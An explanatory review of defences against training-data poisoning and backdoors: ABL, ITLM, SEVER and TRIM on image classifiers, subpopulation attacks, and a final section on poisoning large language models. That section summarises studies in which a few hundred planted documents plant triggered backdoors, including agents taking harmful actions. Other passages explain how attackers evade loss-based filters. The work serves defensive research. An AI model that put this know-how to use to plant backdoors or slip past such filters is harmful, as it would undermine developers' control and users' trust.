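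Some of the lost accuracy seems to come from the target class. In the BadNets test at 10%, robust accuracy (89.0%) was higher than clean accuracy (83.3%). The triggered test images come only from the nine other classes, so poor accuracy on the target class could explain the gap. If the patch no longer affects those nine classes, the network must be right on only about 32% of ordinary target-class images (0.9 × 89.0 + 0.1 × 32 ≈ 83.3). If the target class were "aeroplane", gradient ascent on images with that label would then have taught the network to avoid the label even for real aeroplanes.

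Blended's ASR was below 1%, but the network still misclassified more than a third of the triggered images. Its clean accuracy was 77.3%, so it classified at least 75% of untriggered images from the other nine classes correctly, and the trigger lowered accuracy by ten points or more. This drop may not be a remnant of the backdoor, since laying a picture over the whole image also makes it harder to recognise.

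### Fewer planted images

Some attacks fail at low poisoning rates even without a defence. On the same undefended network, BadNets had an ASR of 50% with 250 planted images (0.5%) but only 1% with 50 images (0.1%). Blended still reached 93% and 56% at the same two rates.

When 50 images are poisoned, at least 450 of the 500 images that ABL isolates are clean. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments with five random seeds, the share of poisoned images among those isolated was very unstable at low poisoning rates, and the final attack success rate varied widely for some attacks. The main tables report only one seed, so a single result at a low poisoning rate is weak evidence of how ABL would perform on another run.

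Detection methods that remove suspected images and retrain did badly even at high poisoning rates. With 10% planted, the average ASR over the eight attacks was 94% after spectral signatures and 95% after activation clustering. Spectral signatures probably did badly partly because the cut-off was set at the 85th percentile, which would flag only 15% of each class. In an attack that changes labels, the target class holds about 5,000 planted and 5,000 genuine images, so even a perfect ranking would catch only 1,500 planted images and leave 3,500. Tran and colleagues had removed more images than they planted. Their method may still rank planted images well here, but a defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate wouldn't know how many to remove.

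### Other networks and datasets

ABL's results depend heavily on the network. These are averages over the eight attacks on CIFAR-10 with 10% planted:

| Network | No defence: ASR / clean accuracy | ABL: ASR / clean accuracy / robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18 | 97.3 / 90.2 | 11.4 / 74.9 / 66.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | 88.7 / 83.2 | 23.7 / 59.2 / 52.3 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 91.4 / 79.8 | 73.3 / 71.1 / 19.4 |
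| VGG-19 | 95.2 / 86.0 | 83.9 / 85.7 / 13.9 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 50.7 / 62.2 | 11.5 / 26.4 / 26.6 |

On VGG-19, ABL stopped only SSBA and otherwise changed little. On EfficientNet-B3, the low ASR doesn't show that ABL is an effective defence, because several attacks had failed to plant a backdoor even without it, and ABL left the network with an accuracy of about 25%.

Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned a vision transformer on poisoned CIFAR-10. ABL left the ASR between 86% and 99.8% for five of six attacks. Against BadNets it brought the ASR to zero, but only because it reduced the model to chance-level clean accuracy (10%).

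Results on other datasets were also mixed. On GTSRB, with the 18-layer ResNet, ABL removed a BadNets backdoor and kept 93.8% clean accuracy, but against Input-aware it left an attack success rate of 69% and clean accuracy of 29%. On Tiny ImageNet, with 5% of the training data poisoned, it was very effective against all the attacks. Wu and colleagues ran only four unlearning epochs on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 20 on the smaller datasets, but did not isolate the effect of that change.

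### The defence effectiveness rate

To compare so many pairs, Wu and colleagues use a single number, the defence effectiveness rate (DER):

DER = [max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2

Both falls are fractions between 0 and 1. Take BadNets with 10% planted on the 18-layer ResNet. ABL lowered the ASR from 95.03% to 0.00% and clean accuracy from 91.32% to 83.32%, so

DER = (0.950 − 0.080 + 1) / 2 = 0.935

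A perfect defence against an attack with an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% scores 1, and a defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. ABL scored about 0.40 against the Input-aware attack, which is worse than using no defence.

The formula gives a point of ASR the same weight as a point of clean accuracy, so it can overrate a defence that damages a model so badly that few people would deploy it. ABL scores 0.86 against SIG at 10%, although the network classifies only 58% of clean images correctly. The wrecked vision transformer scores 0.55, still higher than using no defence.

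DER also doesn't measure whether the defended model classifies triggered images correctly. Wu and colleagues therefore define a robust improvement rate, which replaces the fall in ASR with the rise in robust accuracy. For Blended at 10%, ABL's DER is 0.92 and its robust improvement rate is 0.74.

In the 2024 edition, which covers 12 attacks, most defences had a high DER against BadNets and a low one against Blended on all four datasets. Most also scored much lower on Tiny ImageNet than on the other three datasets. BadNets is a common first test for a new defence, but these results suggest it is an easy one.

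### Why the figures differ from those in the ABL paper

Four attacks appear in the CIFAR-10 tests of both the original paper and BackdoorBench with 10% of the training data poisoned. BackdoorBench found the same or a lower attack success rate (ASR) for all four. For Blend, the ASR was 16.2% in the original paper and 0.7% in BackdoorBench. But clean accuracy was also lower in BackdoorBench, averaging 73% over these attacks compared with about 87% in the original paper. The gap was widest for SIG (57.8% compared with 88.3%).

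The learning rate is a likely cause of ABL's low accuracy in BackdoorBench. Li and colleagues used 0.0001 for unlearning, whereas BackdoorBench used 0.0005, and gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. Re-tests by other groups also indicate that ABL can keep more accuracy than BackdoorBench's settings allowed. Zhao and Wressnegger, for example, measured 88.6% clean accuracy on an 18-layer ResNet.

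Part of the gap for SIG and LC was there before any defence. At a 10% poisoning rate, both attacks put the trigger on every image in the target class, so the network learns to recognise the class by the trigger. Under SIG, the undefended network's clean accuracy fell from 93.6% at a 5% rate to 84.5% at 10%. That drop of 9.1 points is nearly all of the ten points that one class contributes to accuracy.

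Other differences are harder to weigh. Li and colleagues used a small WideResNet for CIFAR-10, and the triggers were not identical. BackdoorBench isolated images with flooding instead of ABL's own loss, but that choice had made little difference in the original experiments. Augmentation may also matter, but the 2022 BackdoorBench paper describes training without it, which is hard to reconcile with the 2024 paper's claim that it slowed the learning of BadNets patches.

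### Filters against an attacker who knows them

None of the eight attacks in BackdoorBench's 2022 tables was tuned against the defence it faced. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) studied attackers who tune their attacks to the defence. They examined availability attacks on linear classifiers, mainly support vector machines.

The defender in their tests removes the most anomalous 5% of each class and trains once on what is left. They considered five ways to measure how anomalous an example is:

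| Filter | What it measures |
|---|---|
| L2 | Distance from the centre of the example's class |
| Slab | The same distance, but only along the line joining the two class centres |
| Loss | Loss under a model trained on all the data, planted examples included |
| SVD | How much of the input lies outside the main directions in which inputs vary |
| k-NN | Distance to the fifth-nearest training example |

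The attacker could add examples equal to at most 3% of the clean data, few enough that every filter could have removed them all. The attacker also knew the clean training data, the test set and the defender's procedure. Koh and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it substantially raised the error against each of the five filters. Their attacks raised the error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam data and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews. Older attacks, designed without considering defences, had all failed against the same filters.

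A loss filter fails against a coordinated group of planted examples because fitting the group greatly reduces the average loss. Suppose a training set of 4,000 examples contains one unusual example with a loss of 3. Fitting it lowers the average loss by less than 0.001, which offsets very little added loss on other examples. If 120 planted examples resemble one another, fitting one fits them all, and the average falls by 0.09. Training may then produce a model that fits the group but fits many genuine examples worse. When the filter ranks the data, the planted examples have a low loss and those genuine examples have a high one.

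The SVD and k-NN filters have a similar weakness. A tight group of planted examples can become one of the main directions of variation, which misleads the SVD filter, and its members are each other's near neighbours, which misleads the k-NN filter. The two distance filters are harder to mislead because planting 3% of the data can barely move a class centre. The attacker has to keep the planted examples within the permitted distance instead, but Koh and colleagues found that these examples can still do damage. Stronger regularisation, a penalty that limits how closely the model fits individual examples, didn't reliably help and could make the classifier more vulnerable.

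### What this means for ITLM and SEVER

The loss filter resembles a single round of ITLM. It fits a model to all the data and ranks the points once within each class. ITLM ranks the whole training set again after every refit, and with a neural network it also trains for less time in the early rounds. Later rounds can therefore correct some first-round mistakes, so an attack that evades the loss filter does not necessarily evade ITLM. They can also reinforce a mistake, as they did with the planted point at (10, 0). Koh and colleagues' result is a good reason to worry about ITLM on coordinated data, but it doesn't measure how ITLM performs.

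SEVER differs from the SVD filter more than their shared mathematics suggests. The SVD filter works on the inputs and uses neither the labels nor a trained model, while SEVER works on gradients at the trained parameters. The SVD filter removes examples that lie far outside the top directions, so it gives a low score to a planted group large enough to create its own main direction. SEVER removes examples that lie far out along the top direction, so it removes a group that creates such a direction among the gradients. When SEVER's designers tested it on Koh and colleagues' attacks, it did much better than filters like the SVD filter, though a few of the attacks still did serious damage.

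### Unlearning when the planted examples are known

ABL can fail because it isolates the wrong images or because gradient ascent does a poor job on the right ones. BackdoorBench's LC test at 10% shows the second problem, which better detection alone would not have fixed because all 500 isolated images were poisoned. Gradient ascent reduced the ASR to zero, but clean accuracy fell from 84.6% to 71.8%, and only 58.5% of triggered images were classified correctly.

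Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) tested unlearning without ABL in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. They gave several practical unlearning methods the planted examples to remove from image classifiers and language models. The methods failed to remove the effects of the poisoning, even with a fairly large amount of computation. The attacks included availability attacks and targeted attacks on chosen test inputs. ABL's unlearning relies on the planted examples all teaching the model one simple rule, which these attacks need not do. ABL's success against triggers is therefore weak evidence that gradient ascent would undo other kinds of poisoning.

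### What a fair test needs

A defence's measured success can depend heavily on the poisoning rate tested. ABL stopped WaNet completely at a 10% poisoning rate but not at all at 5%. A fair test would cover rates from the lowest at which the attack still works on an undefended model up to about 10%, with several random seeds at each rate because results at the low end are the least stable. It should also include datasets with several backdoors at once, since ABL's selection rule failed on these when Alex and colleagues tried them.

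Tests of a defence should assume that the attacker knows how it works. The five filters would have looked safe if tested only against the older attacks. To evade ITLM, an informed attacker would try to give planted examples a low loss early in training. To evade ABL, the attacker would try to give them a high early loss, and to evade SEVER, gradients within the ordinary variation. The adaptive tests of ASD and the decoy shortcut are a start, but a harder test would also use cover samples.

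Tests of these defences often lack an unpoisoned control, though one is easy to run. Most developers who use such a defence will be training on data that nobody has attacked, so the usual drawback for them is the accuracy lost on clean data. BackdoorBench pairs every defence with an attack, so it has no results for a defence on a clean dataset. Reporting accuracy for each class would also help, since a loss confined to the target class can be hard to see in an average over ten classes and would disappear in an average over a thousand.

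A defender has to choose settings without knowing the attack, and the choice of ABL's loss threshold can matter a lot. Against a one-pixel BadNets trigger on CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.9 gave an ASR of 0.03% and clean accuracy of 83.7%, but at 1.3 the network gave every image the attacker's label. In the 2024 edition, by contrast, the threshold made little difference against BadNets and Blended at 5%, so a defender who tested only those two attacks wouldn't have discovered the danger.

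BackdoorBench uses one group of settings for each method. Wu and colleagues use the values recommended in the original paper. If there are none, they search for values that reproduce the published results in one experimental setup and use them throughout. This avoids tuning to each attack, but a poor choice then worsens the method's results in every test, as the unlearning rate may have done for ABL. A fairer procedure would tune each defence on one set of attacks and datasets, fix its settings, and then test it on attacks not used for tuning.

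## Can the defences tell a planted group from a rare genuine one?

In the simplest kind of subpopulation attack, the attacker takes ordinary examples of one natural group, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the training set. This creates a small cluster of examples whose label a model couldn't predict from the rest of the data. Rare genuine examples form clusters like this too, and a model has to learn from them to be accurate on similar cases.

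### Rare groups in genuine data

In Feldman's long-tail account, each class is a mixture of subpopulations, most of them rare. The learner often can't predict the label of one subpopulation from the others.

Suppose that a subpopulation appears exactly once among n training examples. If it makes up a fraction f of all data, getting it wrong adds f to the error rate. The learner doesn't know f, but common subpopulations usually appear more than once and the rarest usually don't appear at all. Feldman therefore weights each possible f by the chance of seeing the subpopulation exactly once, which is proportional to f(1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹. The expected cost of failing to fit the example is

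τ₁ = E[f² · (1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[f · (1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹]

With Feldman's figures of 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, τ₁ is about 0.47/n. The rarest subpopulation has a frequency of 0.09/n, so an example seen once represents, on average, about five times as much data as one from the rarest subpopulation. Fitting examples seen once is therefore worthwhile, even though some of them are useless.

If a mislabelled bird belongs to a subpopulation with many correctly labelled members, the learner can detect the mistake from the others, and memorising the wrong label can do harm. If the bird is the only one of its kind, the learner has nothing to compare it with and does best to trust the label. A subpopulation attack targets a group between these two cases, with some genuine members but few enough for the attacker to outnumber them with poisoned examples.

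*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* also cautions that memorising errors can lower accuracy when there are many of them, and that it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets.

### What happens without the memorised examples

The ImageNet removal test by Feldman and Zhang supports this account, and their second experiment, on CIFAR-100, shows where such losses fall.

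They looked for pairs of a memorised training image and a test image of the same class in which training on the first raised accuracy on the second by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 pairs involving 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those test images depended this strongly on only one training image. They then removed every training image in the pairs, at most 2% of the training set, and retrained. The table gives average accuracy over 100 runs.

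| Test images | Full training set | Paired training images removed |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.1 | 73.5 |
| The 888 in the pairs | 72.1 | 45.4 |

The 888 images account for 2.4 of the 2.5 points lost overall. Feldman and Zhang had selected these images because they depended on the removed ones, so some fall was expected, but accuracy on the other 9,112 hardly changed. The strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which are common in CIFAR-100. Over 80% of the influences they found were weaker, and most of those pairs showed similar-looking subjects from different sets of photographs.

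In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) tried to stop a network from memorising training images. They gave every image a second, random label and added a layer trained to predict it from the network's features. The random label is unrelated to the image, so the layer can succeed only if the features contain details specific to individual images. They used a penalty to train the rest of the network to make these predictions fail.

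On the full ImageNet dataset, with about 1,280 training images per class, the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, with 500 per class, it lowered accuracy. Duplicates shared by the training and test sets explain part of this, because the penalty did less harm on a version of CIFAR-100 without them. The amount of data also matters, since the penalty no longer helped when Becker and colleagues trained on small fractions of ImageNet.

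ImageNet-LT is a version of ImageNet in which some classes deliberately have few training images. When trained on it with the penalty on memorisation, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 images, while accuracy improved on some of the larger ones. Limiting memorisation can therefore help common classes but prevent the network from learning rare ones, and a defence that trims a rare group's examples runs the same risk.

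*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features, not only inputs from the same group.

### An attack that no local learner can resist

Jagielski and colleagues used a simplified form of Feldman's model to prove that some learners cannot resist a subpopulation attack. The data come from k non-overlapping groups, and every example has one of two labels. The learner knows which group each input belongs to and gives each group the single label that produces the fewest training errors. Such a learner is *locally dependent* if it decides each group's label from that group's examples alone.

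For any dataset of n examples, the theorem gives an attack with at most n/k planted examples. After the attack, every locally dependent learner has less than an even chance of returning its original classifier. The proof is short:

1. The k groups share n examples, so the smallest group has at most n/k.
2. The attacker copies every example in that group and flips the labels of the copies.
3. The group now has equal numbers of both labels. The learner would see the same data if the flipped labels were genuine and the original ones planted, so nothing in the group shows which are which.
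4. A locally dependent learner can't use the other groups to decide.

The copies only tie the vote, so the learner could still choose the original label half the time, but one more planted example breaks the tie. If the smallest group has 20 examples, all labelled "yes", then 20 planted examples labelled "no" produce a tie and 21 give the attacker control. Adding a filter doesn't change this if the filter also uses only the group's own examples, because the filter and the learner together are still a locally dependent learner.

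The second bound is useful when the groups differ in size. If the smallest group is a share w of the population, about 2wn planted examples are enough with probability at least 1 − exp(−wn/2). This is because a random sample rarely contains twice as many members of a group as expected. With 1,000 examples, five groups and w = 1%, the first bound allows up to 200 planted examples and the second only 20, with a stated probability of 99.3%. The standard Chernoff bound gives exp(−wn/3), so the general formula is slightly too optimistic, but calculating the probability directly for this example still gives more than 99%.

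Under both bounds, diverse data help the attacker. If 50,000 examples divide into 1,000 groups, the smallest group has at most 50 members, so 51 planted examples, about 0.1% of the training set, are enough to outnumber it.

### Two ways around the theorem

Jagielski and colleagues give two reasons why the theorem may be too pessimistic. The first is that a real learner may not decide each group separately. They say Feldman's work establishes such separate decisions for nearest-neighbour methods, mixture models and some linear models, but only suggests them for neural networks. In their own experiments, some groups were hard to attack, and no group's accuracy fell to zero even with two planted examples for every genuine member.

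Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, studied why groups differ. They counted how many planted examples it took to make a linear classifier get half of a group wrong. When the two classes in a synthetic dataset overlapped heavily, almost every group was easy to attack. When the classes were well separated, the difficulty varied much more and depended on properties such as the group's position. A good predictor in both the synthetic data and a census dataset was

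(clean-data loss of a model that misclassifies the group) − (clean-data loss of the ordinary model)

If the difference is small, a model can get the group wrong and still fit the clean data almost as well, so the attacker has little to overcome. The theorem describes an extreme case, in which only the group's own members provide evidence against the attacker. If a group shares useful features with other groups, those groups also provide evidence about its correct label.

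Second, the theorem covers only automatic defences. A person could check a diverse validation set and notice that accuracy on one group has collapsed. The set must be carefully labelled and include the group under attack.

Trusted test data can also help tell single examples apart. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation research, points out that mislabelled examples and useful rare ones look the same if we measure only how much each one affects the model's prediction for that same example. The useful ones also improve predictions on some test examples. A planted group makes predictions on test examples worse, but we would need correct test labels to see this.

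*APEX* (2026) cites work by D'souza and colleagues which found that noisy examples behave differently during training from unusual but valid ones. This difference may help identify random mistakes, but a planted group has consistent labels, so it could behave more like a valid group.

### TRIM and SEVER on faces and film reviews

Jagielski and colleagues tested SEVER and TRIM (their counterpart of ITLM) on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs. They took a network already trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer on 7,000 images to predict gender.

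The attacker could not see the training set but had a separate sample of similar photographs. The attacker trained a network on this sample and divided the images into 100 clusters by their features. One cluster contained mostly older white men, and another mostly bearded men or men with darker skin. The attacker then chose a cluster, mislabelled images from it and added them to the training set.

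The researchers ran both defences for up to five rounds and set the exact number of images to remove. The table shows target damage, which is the fall in accuracy on the attacked group, for the four groups hit hardest at each planting ratio. Each cell lists the damage in percentage points with no defence, with TRIM and with SEVER, in that order. A negative number means that accuracy was higher than without the attack.

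| Planted images per genuine group member | Hardest-hit group | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 / 1 / −2 | 12 / 12 / 13 | 12 / 3 / 8 | 12 / −7 / −1 |
| 1 | 26 / 16 / 21 | 18 / 18 / 10 | 18 / 15 / 2 | 14 / 6 / 4 |
| 2 | 48 / −2 / 17 | 31 / 6 / 17 | 29 / 19 / 18 | 24 / 26 / 18 |

Both defences helped on average. At the highest ratio, mean damage over the four groups fell from 33 points to 12 with TRIM and 18 with SEVER. But TRIM removed all 48 points of damage from one group and slightly increased the damage to another, from 24 points to 26. SEVER was similarly uneven at the middle ratio, where it reduced damage from 18 points to 2 in one group but only from 26 to 21 in another.

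Small differences in the table mean little. The test set has 6,054 images, or about 60 per cluster, so one image changes a typical group's accuracy by nearly two points. The rise from 24 to 26 is too small to treat as an improvement.

TRIM did worse at classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. With two planted reviews per genuine group member, it did not reduce target damage when the researchers retrained only the last part of BERT, a language model, and reduced it by only about 8% when they retrained the whole model. They again set TRIM to remove exactly as many reviews as the attacker had planted, and they reported no SEVER result for this dataset.

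They also tried two backdoor defences. On UTKFace, activation clustering found every planted image but discarded 25.7% of the training set along with them. The damage to the target group fell only from 22 points to 19, and accuracy on everyone else dropped by nearly four points. Finding the planted examples is therefore not enough if the filter also removes genuine ones the model needs. On IMDB, spectral signatures removed 15% of the training set and found 13% of the planted reviews, about what random removal would achieve.

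### How a filter can delete the genuine side

A small example by Jagielski and colleagues shows how TRIM can make an attack worse. Three groups have 20 genuine points each, and the attacker adds 30 points with the wrong label to the second group. A logistic regression model trained on all the points is biased towards the attacker's label in that group. TRIM then removes the group's genuine points as outliers, and the next model fits the attacker's points even more closely.

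Some simple arithmetic explains this. Suppose that all 50 points in the second group lie close together and the model is free to choose its prediction there. It minimises the loss by giving the attacker's label a probability of 30/50, or 0.6:

| Points in the second group | Probability of their own label | Loss of each | Gradient size of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 planted | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.4 |
| 20 genuine | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.6 |

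TRIM has to remove 30 points and would remove the 20 genuine ones before any of the planted ones. In the next round, all the points left in this area have the attacker's label, so the model gives that label a probability close to 1. The loss on the removed genuine points then rises further, so TRIM does not bring them back.

SEVER can fail for a related reason. The gradients of the 30 planted points and the 20 genuine ones balance, since 30 × 0.4 = 20 × 0.6, but each genuine point has a larger gradient because there are fewer of them. If this direction dominates the variation in the gradients, the genuine points score 0.6² = 0.36 and the planted ones 0.4² = 0.16. Jagielski and colleagues report similar results for SEVER in this example.

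In both methods, the smaller side of a mixed group looks more suspicious. The planted point at (10, 0) misled ITLM through its leverage, but a planted group can also mislead it by outnumbering the genuine examples. Genuine examples aren't guaranteed to be safe even when they are the majority. With half as many planted faces as genuine ones, TRIM still left one group's damage unchanged at 12 points. The filter ranks the whole dataset together, so difficult images from other groups may have filled its removal list.

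Jagielski and colleagues didn't test ABL, but its assumptions fit this attack poorly. The planted faces share no artificial trigger that a network could learn quickly, so the images with the lowest loss would probably be easy genuine ones.

### The cost of trimming too much

A defender who doesn't know how many examples are planted may remove extra ones to be safe. If 500 of 50,000 examples are planted and the filter drops 2,500, at least 2,000 of the dropped examples are genuine, which is about 4% of the genuine data.

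A filter that removed those 2,000 examples at random would take about four from a genuine group of 100, and the group would probably survive. A loss filter removes the examples that the model fits worst, so it could remove all 100, along with 19 other groups of that size.

Feldman's model gives a rough idea of the cost. If each of the 2,000 examples is the only one of its kind and the model gets all of those kinds wrong, the error rate rises by about

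2,000 × 0.47/50,000 = 0.019

or 1.9 percentage points. A defender might accept that as the price of security, although the model would now fail on 2,000 kinds of input. Real trimming should cost less than this, because some genuine examples with a high loss have wrong labels or belong to groups with many other members.

Research on privacy shows a similar pattern. Differential privacy limits how much any single training example can change a model, and so limits memorisation. Feldman cites results in which private training reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST digits, and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. He also cites evidence that less well represented groups lose more accuracy. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) argues that how unusual an example is matters as well as how rare its category is.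 An oddly written 3 can be hard for a private model even though the training set has thousands of other 3s. Trimming could remove examples like this without making any class noticeably smaller.

### A fairness constraint for trimming

In *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training*, Roh, Whang and colleagues (2021) looked for this problem in ITLM. They divided COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people with criminal records will reoffend, into four sets by gender and label. The smallest set had the highest average loss in every epoch, so a loss filter would discard its members at the highest rate.

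They measured unfairness by equalised-odds disparity. Among people with the same true label, this is the largest gap between how often the model predicts "yes" for one gender and how often it does so for everyone. If the model wrongly predicts reoffending for 30% of all non-reoffenders but 44% of those of one gender, the disparity is at least 0.14. Each cell of the table gives accuracy in per cent, then the disparity, with 10% of the training labels flipped to reduce accuracy.

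| Training method | COMPAS | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 50.3 / 0.12 | 66.5 / 0.56 |
| ITLM | 53.6 / 0.15 | 71.6 / 0.42 |
| Roh and colleagues' method | 52.1 / 0.04 | 72.7 / 0.06 |

On COMPAS, ITLM made the model more accurate and less fair. The evidence is limited, because the change in disparity was small and all three models were barely more accurate than chance. On the synthetic data, ITLM improved both accuracy and fairness. It also reduced disparity on COMPAS, from 0.67 to 0.57, when the flipped labels were all in one group. Trimming can therefore help a group if it removes that group's wrong labels, but it does harm if it mainly removes correct examples that are hard to fit.

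Roh and colleagues keep ITLM's preference for low losses but limit how much of each class can come from each gender:

(examples selected with label y from group z) ≤ λ(y, z) · (all examples selected with label y)

For each label, the shares λ add up to 1. An exact solution would take too long, so the method goes through the examples from the lowest loss upwards and skips any that would break its constraints. If a group falls short of its share, its examples count for more in training. For example, if a group should supply 400 of the 1,000 examples with some label but supplies only 250, each one gets a weight of 400/250 = 1.6. After each epoch, the method raises the share of the group with the higher loss. The method needs both the constraints and the weights, since the disparity on COMPAS was 0.11 without the constraints and 0.15 without the weights.

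The constraint stops a loss filter from shrinking one group's influence just because the model fits that group badly, but it doesn't identify planted examples. The method still selects low-loss examples within each group, so a planted majority could displace the genuine members as before. Giving the group more weight would then strengthen the attack. The method did well when Roh and colleagues flipped labels in one group, with a disparity of 0.08 on COMPAS, but these groups were large, whereas the UTKFace attacks targeted clusters of a few dozen people.

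The method also needs to know each person's group, and Roh and colleagues gave it the true share of correct labels. Trusted data affected accuracy more. FR-Train, a competing method, reached 62.0% accuracy on COMPAS with a clean validation set but 50.2% when that set had as many wrong labels as the training data.

### Why average accuracy misses the harm

Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, 50 of which belong to one rare group, and a defence lowers accuracy on that group from 90% to 40%. The model gets 25 more images wrong, so overall accuracy falls by 0.25 percentage points. In Feldman and Zhang's CIFAR-100 experiment, accuracy typically varied by about that much between runs with the same training set.

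A defender can detect the harm by measuring accuracy separately for each group and reporting the lowest figure as well as the average. Comparing models trained on unpoisoned data with and without the defence shows which groups lose accuracy because of it, and target damage on poisoned data shows which groups it fails to protect. Equalised-odds disparity can also reveal unequal treatment, but it compares groups with one another, so it can stay low when a defence harms all of them equally.

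Whether a defender can detect an attack by checking accuracy within groups depends on which groups are checked. Jagielski and colleagues found that an attack on the census data reduced accuracy for Black women who were high-school graduates from 91.4% to 76.7%. A check by race, gender and education would detect that drop. But attacks on clusters usually did more damage than attacks on recorded groups. On UTKFace, with two planted images per genuine member, the five worst-hit clusters lost 34 points of accuracy on average, compared with 19 for the five worst-hit combinations of age and race. A defender could cluster trusted test data in the same way and check accuracy in every cluster.

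Small groups need more test data than an ordinary test set provides. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about seven points with 50 images and 2.5 points with 400. If a defender checks 100 clusters, a few will look bad by chance, so the worst ones need a second test on fresh images.

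## Do these methods work for large language models?

Researchers developed ITLM, SEVER and ABL for regressions and classifiers, mostly with fewer than 100,000 training examples. In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in billions or trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the web. Developers then fine-tune the model on a far smaller collection of requests and good answers. An attacker can plant text at either stage, but the three defences are much more likely to work during fine-tuning.

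### A few hundred documents can be enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each training set. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice as much text. They ran each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

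The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. Planting 250 documents raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's.

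In a second experiment, they continued pretraining an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model, using a trigger that switched its output from English to German. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had seen. The same was true when they fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests that carried a trigger, even as the number of genuine examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. This fits Manoj and Blum's theorem, which doesn't include the size of the genuine dataset.

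The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make an agent (a model that runs commands on a computer) take a harmful action. They pretrained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and then fine-tuned them on clean data. With 250 planted documents, the attack never worked at any size. With 2,500 documents among 100 billion tokens, the largest model took the harmful action at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts. That rate was 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 20% with roughly 500,000, or 0.1% of the data. These are single runs, so they give only a rough idea of the threshold.

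*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer threshold in 161 fine-tuning runs of a 4-billion-parameter model. The backdoor, which also made an agent take an unwanted action, never worked with fewer than 750 planted examples, and it still failed when 750 examples made up 49% of the training data. From about 1,000 examples, it often worked. The number of examples needed therefore varies with the behaviour, but their share of the training data is a poor guide to whether a backdoor will work.

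The share of training data that is poisoned matters more for general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that a model's performance on clean text worsens roughly as a power of that share. An attacker also has to get the poisoned text into the training set, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines how much content injected into web pages survives crawling and filtering.

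### What a fixed-share filter would discard

Suppose that a filter drops a share d of the training set and a share ε is planted. If the filter catches every planted document, and all documents are about the same length, it discards

d/ε − 1

genuine documents for each planted one. The first row of the table is ITLM's backdoor test on CIFAR-10, and the others apply the formula to the models that Souly and colleagues trained with 250 planted documents.

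| Training set | Planted share | Share dropped | Genuine examples lost per planted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 2% | 3 |
| Text for the 600-million-parameter model | 0.0035% | 1% | 285 |
| Text for the 13-billion-parameter model | 0.00016% | 1% | 6,200 |
| Text for the 13-billion-parameter model | 0.00016% | 5% | 31,000 |

For the largest model, 1% of the training data is 2.6 billion tokens, or about 1.5 million documents. Dropping that much at random would hardly matter, since developers already reject much of the text they collect. But a loss filter would drop the 1% that the model predicts worst, which could include most of the text in a rare language or an unusual notation.

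ABL would do more damage if it isolated the same 1%, because it unlearns whatever it isolates. Even if that set included all 250 planted documents, 99.98% of it would be genuine. To avoid this, ABL would have to isolate only a few hundred of about 155 million documents, and nothing in its results suggests that ranking by loss is that precise.

A filter also has to find most of the planted documents. If 100 are too few to create the gibberish backdoor, a filter has to remove 60% of 250 planted documents to guarantee that the attack fails, 96% of 2,500, and 99% of 10,000. An attacker who can publish text automatically may find it easy to plant more. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need near-perfect recall, meaning they must catch almost every planted document.

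### Where pretraining breaks the assumptions

ITLM trains a new model in every round, and ABL ranks examples after 20 epochs. Pretraining is too expensive to repeat for each round, and it often uses most documents only once. Hu and colleagues, for example, pretrained for a single epoch. In a single pass, the model computes its loss on each document before learning from it, so the loss depends on what the model learned from earlier text. The first planted documents may therefore have high loss and later ones low loss. BaDLoss would also need a series of losses for each document, which a single pass doesn't provide.

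A developer could score the whole corpus again with the finished model. This takes about a third of the computing needed for pretraining, because the model makes predictions without updating its parameters. ITLM would then start pretraining again from random parameters.

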